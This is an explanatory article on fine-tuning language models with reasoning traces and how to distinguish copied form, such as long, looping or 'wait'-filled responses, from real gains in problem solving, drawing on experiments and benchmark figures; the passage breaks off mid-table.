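# Superficial reasoning fine-tuning when real training data is scarce, and how to tell it from a genuine reasoning gain

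## What fine-tuning on reasoning traces is, and what would count as a genuine gain

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of ordinary text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. To improve reasoning, developers use examples that contain reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, which are the written steps a person or a model produces before the final answer.

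Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, reproduce a school problem with its trace. In slightly simpler words it runs:

> Two thirds of a class have brown eyes, and half of those students have black hair as well. Six students have both. How big is the class?
>
> Six is half of the brown-eyed group, so that group has 6 × 2 = 12 students. Twelve is two thirds of the class, so the class has 12 × 3/2 = 18.
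>
> 18

Writing out the steps helps because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. Once the model has written "12", it only has to compute 12 × 3/2. A model that gives the class size straight away must do both steps at once.

The trace also has a form that anyone could copy without solving the problem: one equation per sentence, a "so" before each result, and the answer alone on the last line. Misra and colleagues made a faulty copy of this trace by dropping the final division by two. The answer becomes a class of 36 students, but the text reads just as smoothly. Today's reasoning models write much longer traces, up to tens of thousands of tokens, in which they try an approach, abandon it and check what they have. These traces give a student model more form to copy, including phrases such as "wait, let me check".

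### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by copying. The trainer collects prompts and, for each prompt *x*, a response made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, here the trace followed by the answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ to make this sum small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

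Each term is the penalty for one token. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the example's next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The sum covers only the response, because the model does not have to learn to write the question. No term measures whether the answer is right. A trace ending in 36 trains the model in the same way as a trace ending in 18, and the "12" in the middle has the same weight as the "so" before it.

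A stronger model, called the teacher, often writes the responses. The model that trains on its traces is called the student, and the procedure is called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes several small students made this way, which reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (RL) needs no example traces at all. The model writes its own attempts, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For the model that DeepSeek calls R1-Zero, the laboratory sampled 16 attempts per question. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the required tags (so form had a price of its own even here). Training then scored each attempt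 against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 attempts have the tags and 4 have the right answer. The correct attempts get a score of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training shifts the model toward the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method depends on the model sometimes succeeding.

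Researchers measure the result on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. Four of them come up again and again in this literature:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems like the one above, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.
- MATH500: 500 problems from a larger collection of American high-school competition mathematics.
- AIME: a yearly invitational contest for strong high-school students, with 15 questions per paper and whole-number answers from 0 to 999.
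- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; most researchers use its vetted "Diamond" subset.

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

### What it means for real traces to be scarce

A real trace comes from the domain the model will work in, is written by someone or something that solved the problem, and has a checked result. Few people write such traces. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote 200 training answers by hand for *LIMA* and called the work "laborious", even though these were a helpful assistant's answers and needed no hard derivations. *DeepSeek-R1* identifies dependence on human traces as an obstacle to scaling, and adds that a model that copies people's steps can't perform better than those people. R1-Zero was trained without SFT partly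 for that reason.

Answers are far more often published without the reasoning steps than with them. Three quarters of the LIMA examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, where people post the finished answer and leave out their failed attempts. Much professional material also omits the steps, as when a medical record gives the diagnosis or a software repository gives the repaired code. RL can use an answer alone if a program can check it, but SFT on traces needs someone to supply the missing steps.

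The most capable models write enormous numbers of traces, but their makers withhold them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens but offers a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a separate model, but Anthropic's newer models omit it unless the developer asks for it.

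A summary may be a poor replacement. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, relays a comparison that OpenAI made on coding and defensive-security tasks. After SFT and a little RL, students that had trained on a teacher's exact traces did better than students that had trained on high-level summaries. OpenAI published this in support of hiding its traces, so it had a reason to want the result, though the result is hardly surprising. Ways around the restriction exist. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, mentions a method that recovers hidden traces by replaying encrypted blocks from one model to another, and points out that it breaks the providers' terms. (Wang has a trace-writing service to offer instead.)

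Traces in general are still plentiful. Models with downloadable weights show their reasoning in full, including OpenAI's own gpt-oss, as the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. A developer can collect a million such traces over a weekend. They count as real only where the open model can solve the problems and somebody can confirm that it did. Usually neither condition holds in the domains where people most want a better model.

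### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on a thousand reasoning traces, and it now produces long, orderly working. The model may have learned only the form of reasoning and solve no more problems than before, which would be the purest form of superficial reasoning fine-tuning.

The model may instead solve more problems because training made it use an ability it already had more reliably. Before training, it could work out the size of the class, but only some of the time or with the right prompt. Now it does so nearly every time. Researchers call this elicitation.

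Training may instead produce a new ability, so that the trained model can solve problems the base model could not have solved even with good prompting and many attempts. A single training run may well have all of these effects, on different problems.

Released ability is hard to distinguish from new ability because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost every string of tokens. In the strict sense, a base model "can" already write any proof. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce on a finite budget of sampling and search. Training that makes behaviors inside the set more frequent is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. They accept that the set depends on the budget. Someone who allows ten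 attempts per problem and someone who allows ten thousand can disagree about whether an ability is new without either being wrong, so a claim of new ability should state the number of attempts allowed.

### Why the score does not settle it

Two models can make the same gain on a test even though only one of them has become able to solve new problems. Suppose two base models both score 10% on a test of 100 problems. Model A solves each problem in one of every ten attempts, while Model B always solves ten of the problems and never solves the other ninety. Fine-tuning raises both scores to 60%. Model A has only become more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, but Model B can now solve at least fifty problems that it never solved before.

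Sampling more attempts per problem before training would have distinguished A from B. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 50 attempts per problem, A would have solved more than 99% of the test problems, and B would still have solved 10%. Actual models lie somewhere between A and B, so the question is harder to settle in practice.

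Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, also argue that the usual training measurements may not distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. Both can start from the same score, and both can raise accuracy as the data grows. A latent ability can even look like a missing one. In their example, "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all fair replies to "What is 2 + 2?", but a model that favors the third reply scores zero on an arithmetic test, even if it can add. One training example may be enough to show the model which kind of reply is wanted, and its score then jumps although it has learned no arithmetic.

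Knowing the training method does not help much in identifying a genuine gain either. Li and Liu argue that the common view of SFT as imitation and RL as discovery is too coarse. SFT can teach a model something new when the traces contain information the base model lacked. RL that keeps the model close to where it started mostly makes rare successes common, which can raise benchmark scores substantially.

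Judging traces by how they read can overrate bad reasoning, as with the smooth trace that ends in 36, or underrate good reasoning. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, yet its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL.

Misra and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a small base model, OLMo-2 with one billion parameters, on GSM8K traces with deliberately added errors. As the share of traces with errors rose to 100%, the chance of a correct answer within two attempts fell from 43.61% to 13.80%. They then applied RL, and accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of the share of errors, within half a percentage point of the model first trained on clean traces. Evaluating the models only after SFT would have missed that even the worst of them could recover.

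How much this proves is debatable, because the RL stage was long and used the whole GSM8K training set, so some of the recovery may be new learning. The result also comes from one small model on one easy benchmark. But it still shows that bad traces, and even a bad score, right after SFT are weak evidence that the ability is out of reach.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The question of whether fine-tuning teaches form or substance is older than reasoning models. Discussions of it usually start with LIMA, in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without RL, to test what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, meaning training a base model to respond usefully to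 people, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's response as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, a striking result in 2023 for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples. But the judges were comparing two responses to requests such as planning a trip or writing a story, and a response can win that comparison on tone and layout. The LIMA paper did not test whether the hypothesis holds for mathematics, where the answer is right or wrong. Other researchers have since tested this by varying the number of examples.

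*LIMA* suggests that format and reasoning are not entirely separate. Its hand-written answers mostly began by acknowledging the question before answering it. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this consistent format generally improved performance, and guessed that it helped the model form a chain of thought. If so, a gain that comes from format may still be a gain in problems solved, because the format gives the model room to calculate.

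The hypothesis is also loosely worded. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition. Supporters cite how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, or how much a good prompt can do alone. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more training, which should not happen if the capability was there from the start. Without a more precise statement of the hypothesis, the two sides can keep arguing from different definitions, because it is nearly always true if a capability is anything the base model manages once in a thousand tries, but often false if a capability is only what the model does reliably. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose restating the hypothesis in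 terms of program length.

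## What superficial reasoning looks like in a model's output

Superficial reasoning is easiest to see on a problem that the model could solve before training. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, tested small models on sums such as this one:

$$(14 \times 21 \times 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) - 11 + 59 + 71 + 60$$

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, worked through the problem in a dozen short lines and got the correct answer, 11,440. After supervised fine-tuning on 8,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1, the same model wrote more than 5,000 tokens and answered 11,430.

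The longer response reaches 11,250 without a mistake. The model then adds 59 in two parts and wrongly writes that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290. Later it gets stuck on 11,370 + 60, which it restates more than a dozen times between remarks such as "let me verify". It rechecks the whole calculation three times, repeats 11,250 + 50 = 11,290 each time, and adds "Correct" on the last pass. It also tries adding 59, 71 and 60 first, which could have exposed the error, but it makes another mistake and gets 11,340. It then rejects this method, wrongly claiming that it breaks the order of operations.

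This response shows nearly every sign of superficial reasoning: far more text, phrases of reflection, restated equations, a near-loop, effort out of proportion to the task, and a wrong answer in place of an earlier right one. Most of these signs can appear in good reasoning too. After training on 64,000 traces, the model's response to the same problem was still very long. It worked out 14 × 21 × 38 several times and announced one check after another. But some of the checks used a different method (for example, 294 × 38 as 300 × 38 − 6 × 38), their arithmetic was right, and so was the answer. A program that only counted tokens and phrases would have trouble telling the two responses apart.

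### The experiments in *Through the Valley*

Luo and colleagues tested how the number of long traces affects small models. They used nine instruction-tuned models: five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion, and Google's Gemma-3-1B. The traces came from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection of about 225,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers kept one correct trace per problem and dropped the few longer than 16,384 tokens. They then made training sets of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 220,000 traces, and trained a fresh copy of each model on each set.

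They tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, an easier contest from the same American series as AIME. A reasoning model that always picks the most likely next token tends to repeat itself, so they sampled at a temperature of 0.6. (Temperature sets how random each choice of token is, and zero means no randomness.) They also limited each choice to the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. They averaged scores over eight attempts per problem on AIME and AMC and four on MATH500, and cut off each response at 16,384 tokens.

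After training on 8,000 traces, accuracy had fallen in all three model families and responses had become much longer. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, fell from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%. With more traces, all but the two weakest models recovered, and the larger models recovered sooner. The 14B model was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces, while the 1.5B model needed 32,000 to get slightly above its own. After 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14% before training, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

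Luo and colleagues found that models picked up the language of reflection much sooner than any benefit from it. They searched MATH500 responses for "recheck", "reconsider", "double-check" and similar expressions, and also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each response showed reflection. After 8,000 traces, the share of reflective responses from the Qwen models had risen from under 5% to about 75%, but the models scored worse than before. GPT-4o-mini was told to count reflection whether or not the answer was right, and to put very repetitive responses in a separate class. "Wait" was not on the list of expressions, so repetitive loops probably don't explain the 75%.

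Reflective responses from the 1.5B and 3B models were about 2,000 tokens longer than non-reflective ones, regardless of the number of training traces. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that copied reflection makes responses longer. It may, but a longer response also has more chances to include one of the listed expressions, and a hard problem can lead to both length and reflection.

Contest problems require knowledge and a choice of method as well as calculation. To test calculation alone, the researchers generated 400 random sums like the one above, each with 5 to 15 operations on numbers from 1 to 100 and only whole-number intermediate results. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's average response to these sums grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, or at least 240 tokens per operation, and its accuracy fell by 30%. Most other models showed the same pattern. The exceptions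 were the two smallest Llama models, whose accuracy had started below 20% and had little room to fall.

### How much of the fall comes from the set-up

The cutoff at 16,384 tokens may account for some of the lost accuracy, because a response that reaches it without an answer counts as wrong. An average length can hide such responses. If nine in ten responses to the sums averaged 2,200 tokens and the tenth ran to the cutoff, the overall average would be about 3,600. The model could then lose up to ten points of accuracy by failing to stop, even if it made no arithmetic mistakes.

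The training settings also changed with the amount of data. The batch size, which is the number of traces used for each weight update, rose from 8 for the smallest training set to 128 for the two largest. The number of passes over the data fell from four to two, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed the same. All the runs therefore made about 3,000 to 4,000 updates, but each update in the 8,000-trace run used far fewer traces and so was noisier. The largest run also processed almost fourteen times as many traces in total, counting repeats. The fall at 8,000 traces may reflect noisy or insufficient training as well as a shortage of different examples.

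Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that a smaller training set gave better results when the number of weight updates was held fixed. They trained Olmo3-7B, an open base model, for 51,200 updates, each on one trace. One pass over 51,200 traces gave an average of 17% on AIME and GPQA, while 32 passes over 1,600 traces gave 39%. The model trained for a single pass finished only 24% of its responses within 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. So having few traces does not by itself cause a low score, and a low score may partly mean that the model has not yet learned to stop.

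Those were base models, but Luo and colleagues began with models that already gave short, competent solutions and could lose that skill. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes the same risk in training a model for mathematical olympiads. It reports that a model with too little training on long traces circles around the same ideas, repeats intermediate claims and keeps going without decisive progress. The team used the share of cut-off responses as a warning that the model needed more training.

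### Why a longer response may contain more errors

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to accumulated errors, since every additional step is another chance to go wrong. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the simplest version of this argument. Suppose a solution has *N* steps, each step fails with probability ε independently of the others, and the answer is right only if every step is right. Then:

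$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

At 98% accuracy per step, a 10-step solution succeeds 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time, and a 60-step solution succeeds 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30% of the time. On these assumptions, a model could lose more than half its accuracy by writing longer solutions, without getting worse at any single step.

In real traces, an error is more likely after another error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, on tasks where a model must keep track of a changing state. When errors cluster like this, more traces contain no errors than if the same number of errors were spread evenly. The sum above is an extreme case, because each recheck contained exactly the same slip.

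The formula also leaves out correction, which is the purpose of checking. If checks caught half of all errors, ε would fall to 0.01 and 60 steps would succeed 55% of the time. Some steps also don't affect the answer, especially in a padded response. The wrong total of 11,340 did no harm in itself, because the model discarded it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes similar objections, arguing that a model can look back over its earlier text and that error rates sometimes fall along a sequence. It also argues that taking the most common answer from several attempts improves accuracy, which would be surprising if errors built up uniformly. That argument is weaker, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common with only 30% of the attempts.

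Training may also have made the model less accurate at each step. Before training, the 3B model added 59 to 11,250 in one step and got it right. Afterward it failed at 11,250 + 50. If accuracy per step drops from 99% to 95%, success on a ten-step sum drops from about 90% to 60%, even with no added steps. The arithmetic test recorded total length and final accuracy, so its results are consistent with either errors accumulating over longer solutions or damage to the model's arithmetic. Counting errors per step before and after training would help distinguish the two.

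### Loops and responses that never end

Small models trained on long traces often fail by repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this with a repeat rate, the share of a model's wrong answers that are excessively long and repetitive. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to look for identical sentences that occurred much more than ten times, not counting "wait" on its own. A 1.5B model trained on 1,000 long DeepSeek-R1 traces had a repeat rate above 60%. In one such response, the model wrote "wait" 577 times and a single paragraph 180 times, and never gave an answer.

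The researchers also tested models trained on 1,000 shorter traces from Google's Gemini, and these repeated themselves less. But the accuracy figures suggest that the long traces were better training data. On MATH500, the 3B model scored 63% when trained on long traces and 58% when trained on shorter ones, while the 7B models scored 77% and 74%. The repeat rate is measured only on wrong answers, so it can rise while the model solves more problems.

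Some loops begin when the model has almost finished. One question gave the domain of log *x*² as *x* < *a* or *x* > *b* and asked for *a* + *b*. DeepSeek's 1.5B student worked out that the domain was every number except zero, which makes *a* and *b* both zero, but then repeated the same paragraph until it hit the length limit. Zhang and colleagues found that in 87.5% of cases, the token that ends a response was among the five most likely next tokens at the end of each repeated block. When they raised that token's probability, the student's average response shrank from about 5,900 tokens to 2,600 while accuracy stayed near 81%, which suggests that much of the extra text wasn't helping.

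*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some sequence of 30 items occurs in it at least 20 times, which can be checked without a judge. On AIME problems at temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the gap shows that the student learned it imperfectly. The student looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

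Low sampling temperature is the main explanation for looping other than superficial reasoning. Every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperature, and most loops disappeared when they raised it. But the student still wrote longer responses than its teacher at high temperature, so the added randomness suppressed the loops without removing their cause.

Wrong answers also tend to be longer and more hedged than right ones, whether the model learned to reason by copying or by reward, so length and hedging are weaker evidence of imitation than they may seem. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sorted MATH500 responses into tenths by length. DeepSeek's 7B student reached 91% accuracy in its best tenth but only 24% among its longest responses. A cutoff at 8,192 tokens must have contributed to that low figure, but its teacher, DeepSeek-R1,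 fell only from 93% to 44% under the same cutoff. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared attempts at the same visual puzzles and found that reasoning models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, while people's were shorter. The models' failed traces also had about 0.4 more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than successful traces of equal length.

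### Effort that does not follow difficulty

A solver with a good sense of difficulty should spend more effort on harder problems, and reasoning models do this to some extent. According to MIT News, de Varda and Fedorenko found that models used the most tokens on the kinds of problem that took people longest. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles with colored grids took the most of both.

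Hu, Peng and colleagues tested whether students learn this from a teacher's traces in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (January 2026). They compared DeepSeek-R1, six students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters trained on its traces, and an instruction-tuned counterpart of each student that had not been trained on them. The problems covered arithmetic in figures and in words, syllogisms, logical consistency, relations between objects, and everyday causes. For each model, the researchers correlated the logarithm of its token count with the logarithm of the time people needed to solve the problems. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

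The average correlation with human effort was 0.64 for the teacher, 0.34 for the students, and 0.53 for the students' counterparts that had not been trained on the traces. Yet the students solved more problems than those counterparts, 90.0% on average against 85.7%. They also had plenty of training data, since DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples. A model can therefore allocate effort poorly despite a real gain in accuracy and a large training set.

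A uniform increase in response length can't explain the lower correlation between the logarithm of length and human difficulty. Hu and colleagues suggest that a student multiplies the length of its old responses by about 2.44 regardless of difficulty, but this would add the same constant to every logarithm and leave the correlation unchanged. The 2.44 figure comes from comparing whole models by their average tokens relative to accuracy, so it is weak evidence about individual problems. For the correlation to fall, some responses must have grown much more than others in a way that human difficulty does not predict.

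Loops could produce that. Hu and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, and at that setting Pipis and colleagues saw DeepSeek's 1.5B student loop in 76% of its responses to AIME problems. The problems in the human comparison are much easier, so loops were probably rarer, but a few very long responses to easy questions would weaken the correlation considerably. Length alone seems a less likely cause. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), a follow-up with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, found that the match with human times stayed the same across three settings for reasoning effort.

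Other evidence suggests that students do adjust their effort on familiar material. Zhai and colleagues cut DeepSeek's 7B student off partway through its correct traces and made it answer. It needed about 4.5 steps of its trace to answer the easiest MATH500 problems correctly, and about 32 for the hardest. Its traces also grew longer with difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that trace length followed difficulty on problems close to the training data but not on structurally different ones, where models wrote excessively long traces even for trivial tasks. That may reconcile the two findings, since the student's training included a lot of mathematics and perhaps much less everyday causal reasoning. A test of effort should therefore include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem.

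### Counting the signs

Each sign is more informative when compared with a baseline than as a total. The most useful baseline is the same model before training, run on the same problems with the same temperature and token limit. Counts of reflective phrases need particular care. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that some reasoning steps, such as proposing a hypothesis, become more frequent as problems get harder, and concluded that the position and context of such steps matter more than their presence. Phrase counts also can't show whether a reflection changes the answer.

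A fall in accuracy also needs checking on more than one task. *ReJump* (2025) compared students with their base models and found that the students explored, verified and overthought more. This habit could make them less accurate than the base model on MATH500 but more accurate on Game of 24, a puzzle that rewards trying many combinations of four numbers.

The counts below require only saved responses and correct answers. Those for effort also require an independent measure of difficulty, such as human solving time or the untrained model's failure rate, which is easier to obtain.

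| Sign | How to count it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | Median and mean tokens per response, before and after training | The problems need more working, and accuracy rises with length |
| More phrases of reflection | Phrases from a fixed list per 1,000 characters, with "wait" on the list | Harder problems, or checks that find real errors |
| Restated equations | Share of equations that already appeared earlier in the same response | A final solution that repeats the working, or a deliberate second calculation |
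| Loops | Share of responses in which some 30-word sequence occurs at least 20 times | Temperature at or near zero |
| Unfinished responses | Share that reach the token limit without ending | A limit too low for the problems |
| Wrong answers longer than right ones | Median length of wrong and right attempts at the same problem | Ordinary struggle, which models trained by RL also show |
| Effort that does not follow difficulty | Correlation between the logarithm of length and a measure of difficulty, with loops counted separately | Problems of nearly equal difficulty, or a few extreme lengths |
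| Flat or falling accuracy | Pass@1 before and after training, over all responses and over finished ones | A test the model had already mastered, a grader that misses the new answer format, or poor training settings |

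## Why a small set of traces teaches form before substance

A model picks up the phrases of a reasoning trace before the reasoning because the phrases recur in every training example, while most inferences occur only once. Take an invented set of 800 long traces on contest mathematics, each with 5,000 tokens in 125 paragraphs. A count might look like this:

| What the traces contain | Per trace | In all 800 |
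|---|---|---|
| "Wait" at the start of a paragraph | 25 | 20,000 |
| An announced check, such as "let me verify" | 10 | 8,000 |
| "Okay" as the first word | 1 | 800 |
| The token that ends the response | 1 | 800 |
| A particular method, such as counting by remainders | in 1 trace of 40 | 20 |
| The step that solves one particular problem | in 1 trace only | 1 |

SFT gives all these tokens the same weight. To choose a token, the model first computes a raw score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and then turns the scores into probabilities. At one position in a trace, the loss changes with the score of a token *v* as follows:

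$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial z_v} = p_\theta(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t]$$

The last term is 1 if *v* is the token in the example and 0 otherwise. Each example therefore raises the score of its own next token, and raises it more the lower the probability the model assigned to that token. "Wait" gets 20,000 updates in much the same direction. The step that solves one problem gets only one update per pass over the data, and the next problem needs a different step.

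Much of the gain from learning to use "wait" is also a matter of form and requires no mathematics. In the invented set, a fifth of all paragraphs open with the word. If the base model gives it a 1% chance each time, the average penalty for predicting whether a paragraph opens with "wait" is 0.93. A model that gives it a 20% chance regardless of the problem cuts that penalty to 0.50. To cut it further, the model has to predict which paragraphs open with "wait". That depends on whether the previous paragraph contains something doubtful, so it takes some understanding of the problem.

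The argument so far rests on made-up numbers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured part of the effect in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*. They randomly reassigned the answers among the prompts in 1% of a training set, then fine-tuned a model on that portion. Because the answers no longer matched their prompts, the model could learn mainly what the answers had in common. The researchers classed tokens that became easier to predict as boilerplate and the rest as reasoning. In the function name "smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2", only "smart_phones" was classed as reasoning.

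During ordinary supervised fine-tuning, reasoning tokens typically kept a higher loss than boilerplate tokens. When Ye and colleagues gave more weight to whichever group had the higher loss, Llama-3-8B's average on four tool-use benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 59.3. Their data followed a rigid template of thought, action and input, which makes boilerplate easy to isolate. Tokens in long mathematical traces would be harder to sort, because a word like "wait" can be either boilerplate or part of the reasoning.

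A word that recurs in training traces can even come to trigger reasoning. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a trace, and its traces usually open with "Okay". In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the model in its no-reasoning mode and started its answer with "Okay". Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 21% to 55%, compared with 72% in full reasoning mode, and the number of times it wrote "wait" rose from 447 to 19,360. In another model, whose training traces open with "We need", the trigger was "We". Qwen3-8B was trained on far more than 800 traces, so this result is little evidence of how fast a model learns such a cue. But the 34-point gain shows that learned form can bring real ability with it.

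### Style errors level off first

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) report an early measurement of how form is learned before substance in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on 100 examples, 1,000 examples or the full training set of GSM8K. Every example had the same format, with sub-questions and their answers followed by a delimiter and the final answer. GPT-4o checked each wrong test answer for format, reasoning and arithmetic errors, and could mark more than one kind in the same answer. Format errors leveled off at about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew. The same pattern appeared on questions that require combining several facts.

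They also showed how badly a judge of style can go wrong. One copy of the model trained on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The chat-trained copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the other copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the chat-trained copy's responses in 84.4% of comparisons and the other's in 0.24%. (On the fact-combining questions, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model.)

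Every run made three passes over its data, so the model trained on 100 examples processed 300 in total, and the one trained on about 7,500 processed about 22,500. Reasoning errors may have kept falling because of the additional training rather than the greater variety of problems. GSM8K traces are also only a few lines long. Later experiments use long traces, track the model during training, and separate the number of examples from the amount of training.

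### The dip and the recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long trace from Qwen3-32B that reached the correct answer. Each weight update used 256 traces, so one pass through the data took 80 updates, and the full run made eight passes. They tested checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at intervals during training. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

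| Updates | Passes | MATH500 | Tokens per MATH500 response | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8% | 1,100 | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | ¼ | 68.2% | 22,700 | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 40 | ½ | 88.1% | 7,300 | 40.3% | 45.4% |
| 80 | 1 | 90.6% | 6,700 | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| 160 | 2 | 93.4% | 6,100 | 51.7% | 61.7% |
| 320 | 4 | 94.9% | 5,400 | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| 640 | 8 | 95.3% | 5,300 | 63.4% | 68.4% |

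After 20 updates, when the model had seen about 5,000 traces once each, it scored worse than before training on all three tests and wrote twenty times as much on MATH500. Even if every wrong response ran to the 32,768-token limit, the right ones would still have averaged about 18,000 tokens. So the model could still solve two thirds of the problems, but it either took far longer than necessary to reach the answer or kept writing after it had it.

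Reflective phrases also became more common early in training and then less common. Ren and colleagues counted expressions such as "wait", "hold on" and "mistake" in the model's GPQA responses. In wrong responses, the rate rose from 0.8 per 1,000 tokens before training to 25.7 after 40 updates, then fell to 9.9 by the end. In correct responses, it peaked at 14.7 and ended at 9.2. The model's score rose as these rates fell from their peaks.

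On one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates derived an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens without finding a simpler approach. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, got a different result by a second method, then found the step with the error and corrected it.

Ren and colleagues suggest using response length as a rough sign of how far training has progressed, because responses are longest around when scores are lowest, then shrink as scores recover. The timing is only approximate. On the coding benchmark, accuracy was lowest after 20 updates, but responses were longest after 40. On AIME, accuracy had already risen from 15% to 24% at the checkpoint with the longest responses.

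A model may learn to continue a trace before it learns to stop because it sees more examples of continuing. In the invented set, the end-of-response token occurs once per trace, after thousands of other tokens, while phrases that prolong the trace occur dozens of times. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

The dip also appeared with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and with a constant learning rate, so neither the original teacher nor the usual gradual lowering of the rate explains it. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B base model fell from 74.5% to 20.1% on MATH500 before reaching 92.9%. But its IFEval score recovered only partly, falling from 55.2% to 26.5% and ending at 42.3%.

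### Seeing the same traces again

A longer run adds both updates and repeated exposure to the same traces. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640 and varied the data:

| Different traces | Passes | Traces per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
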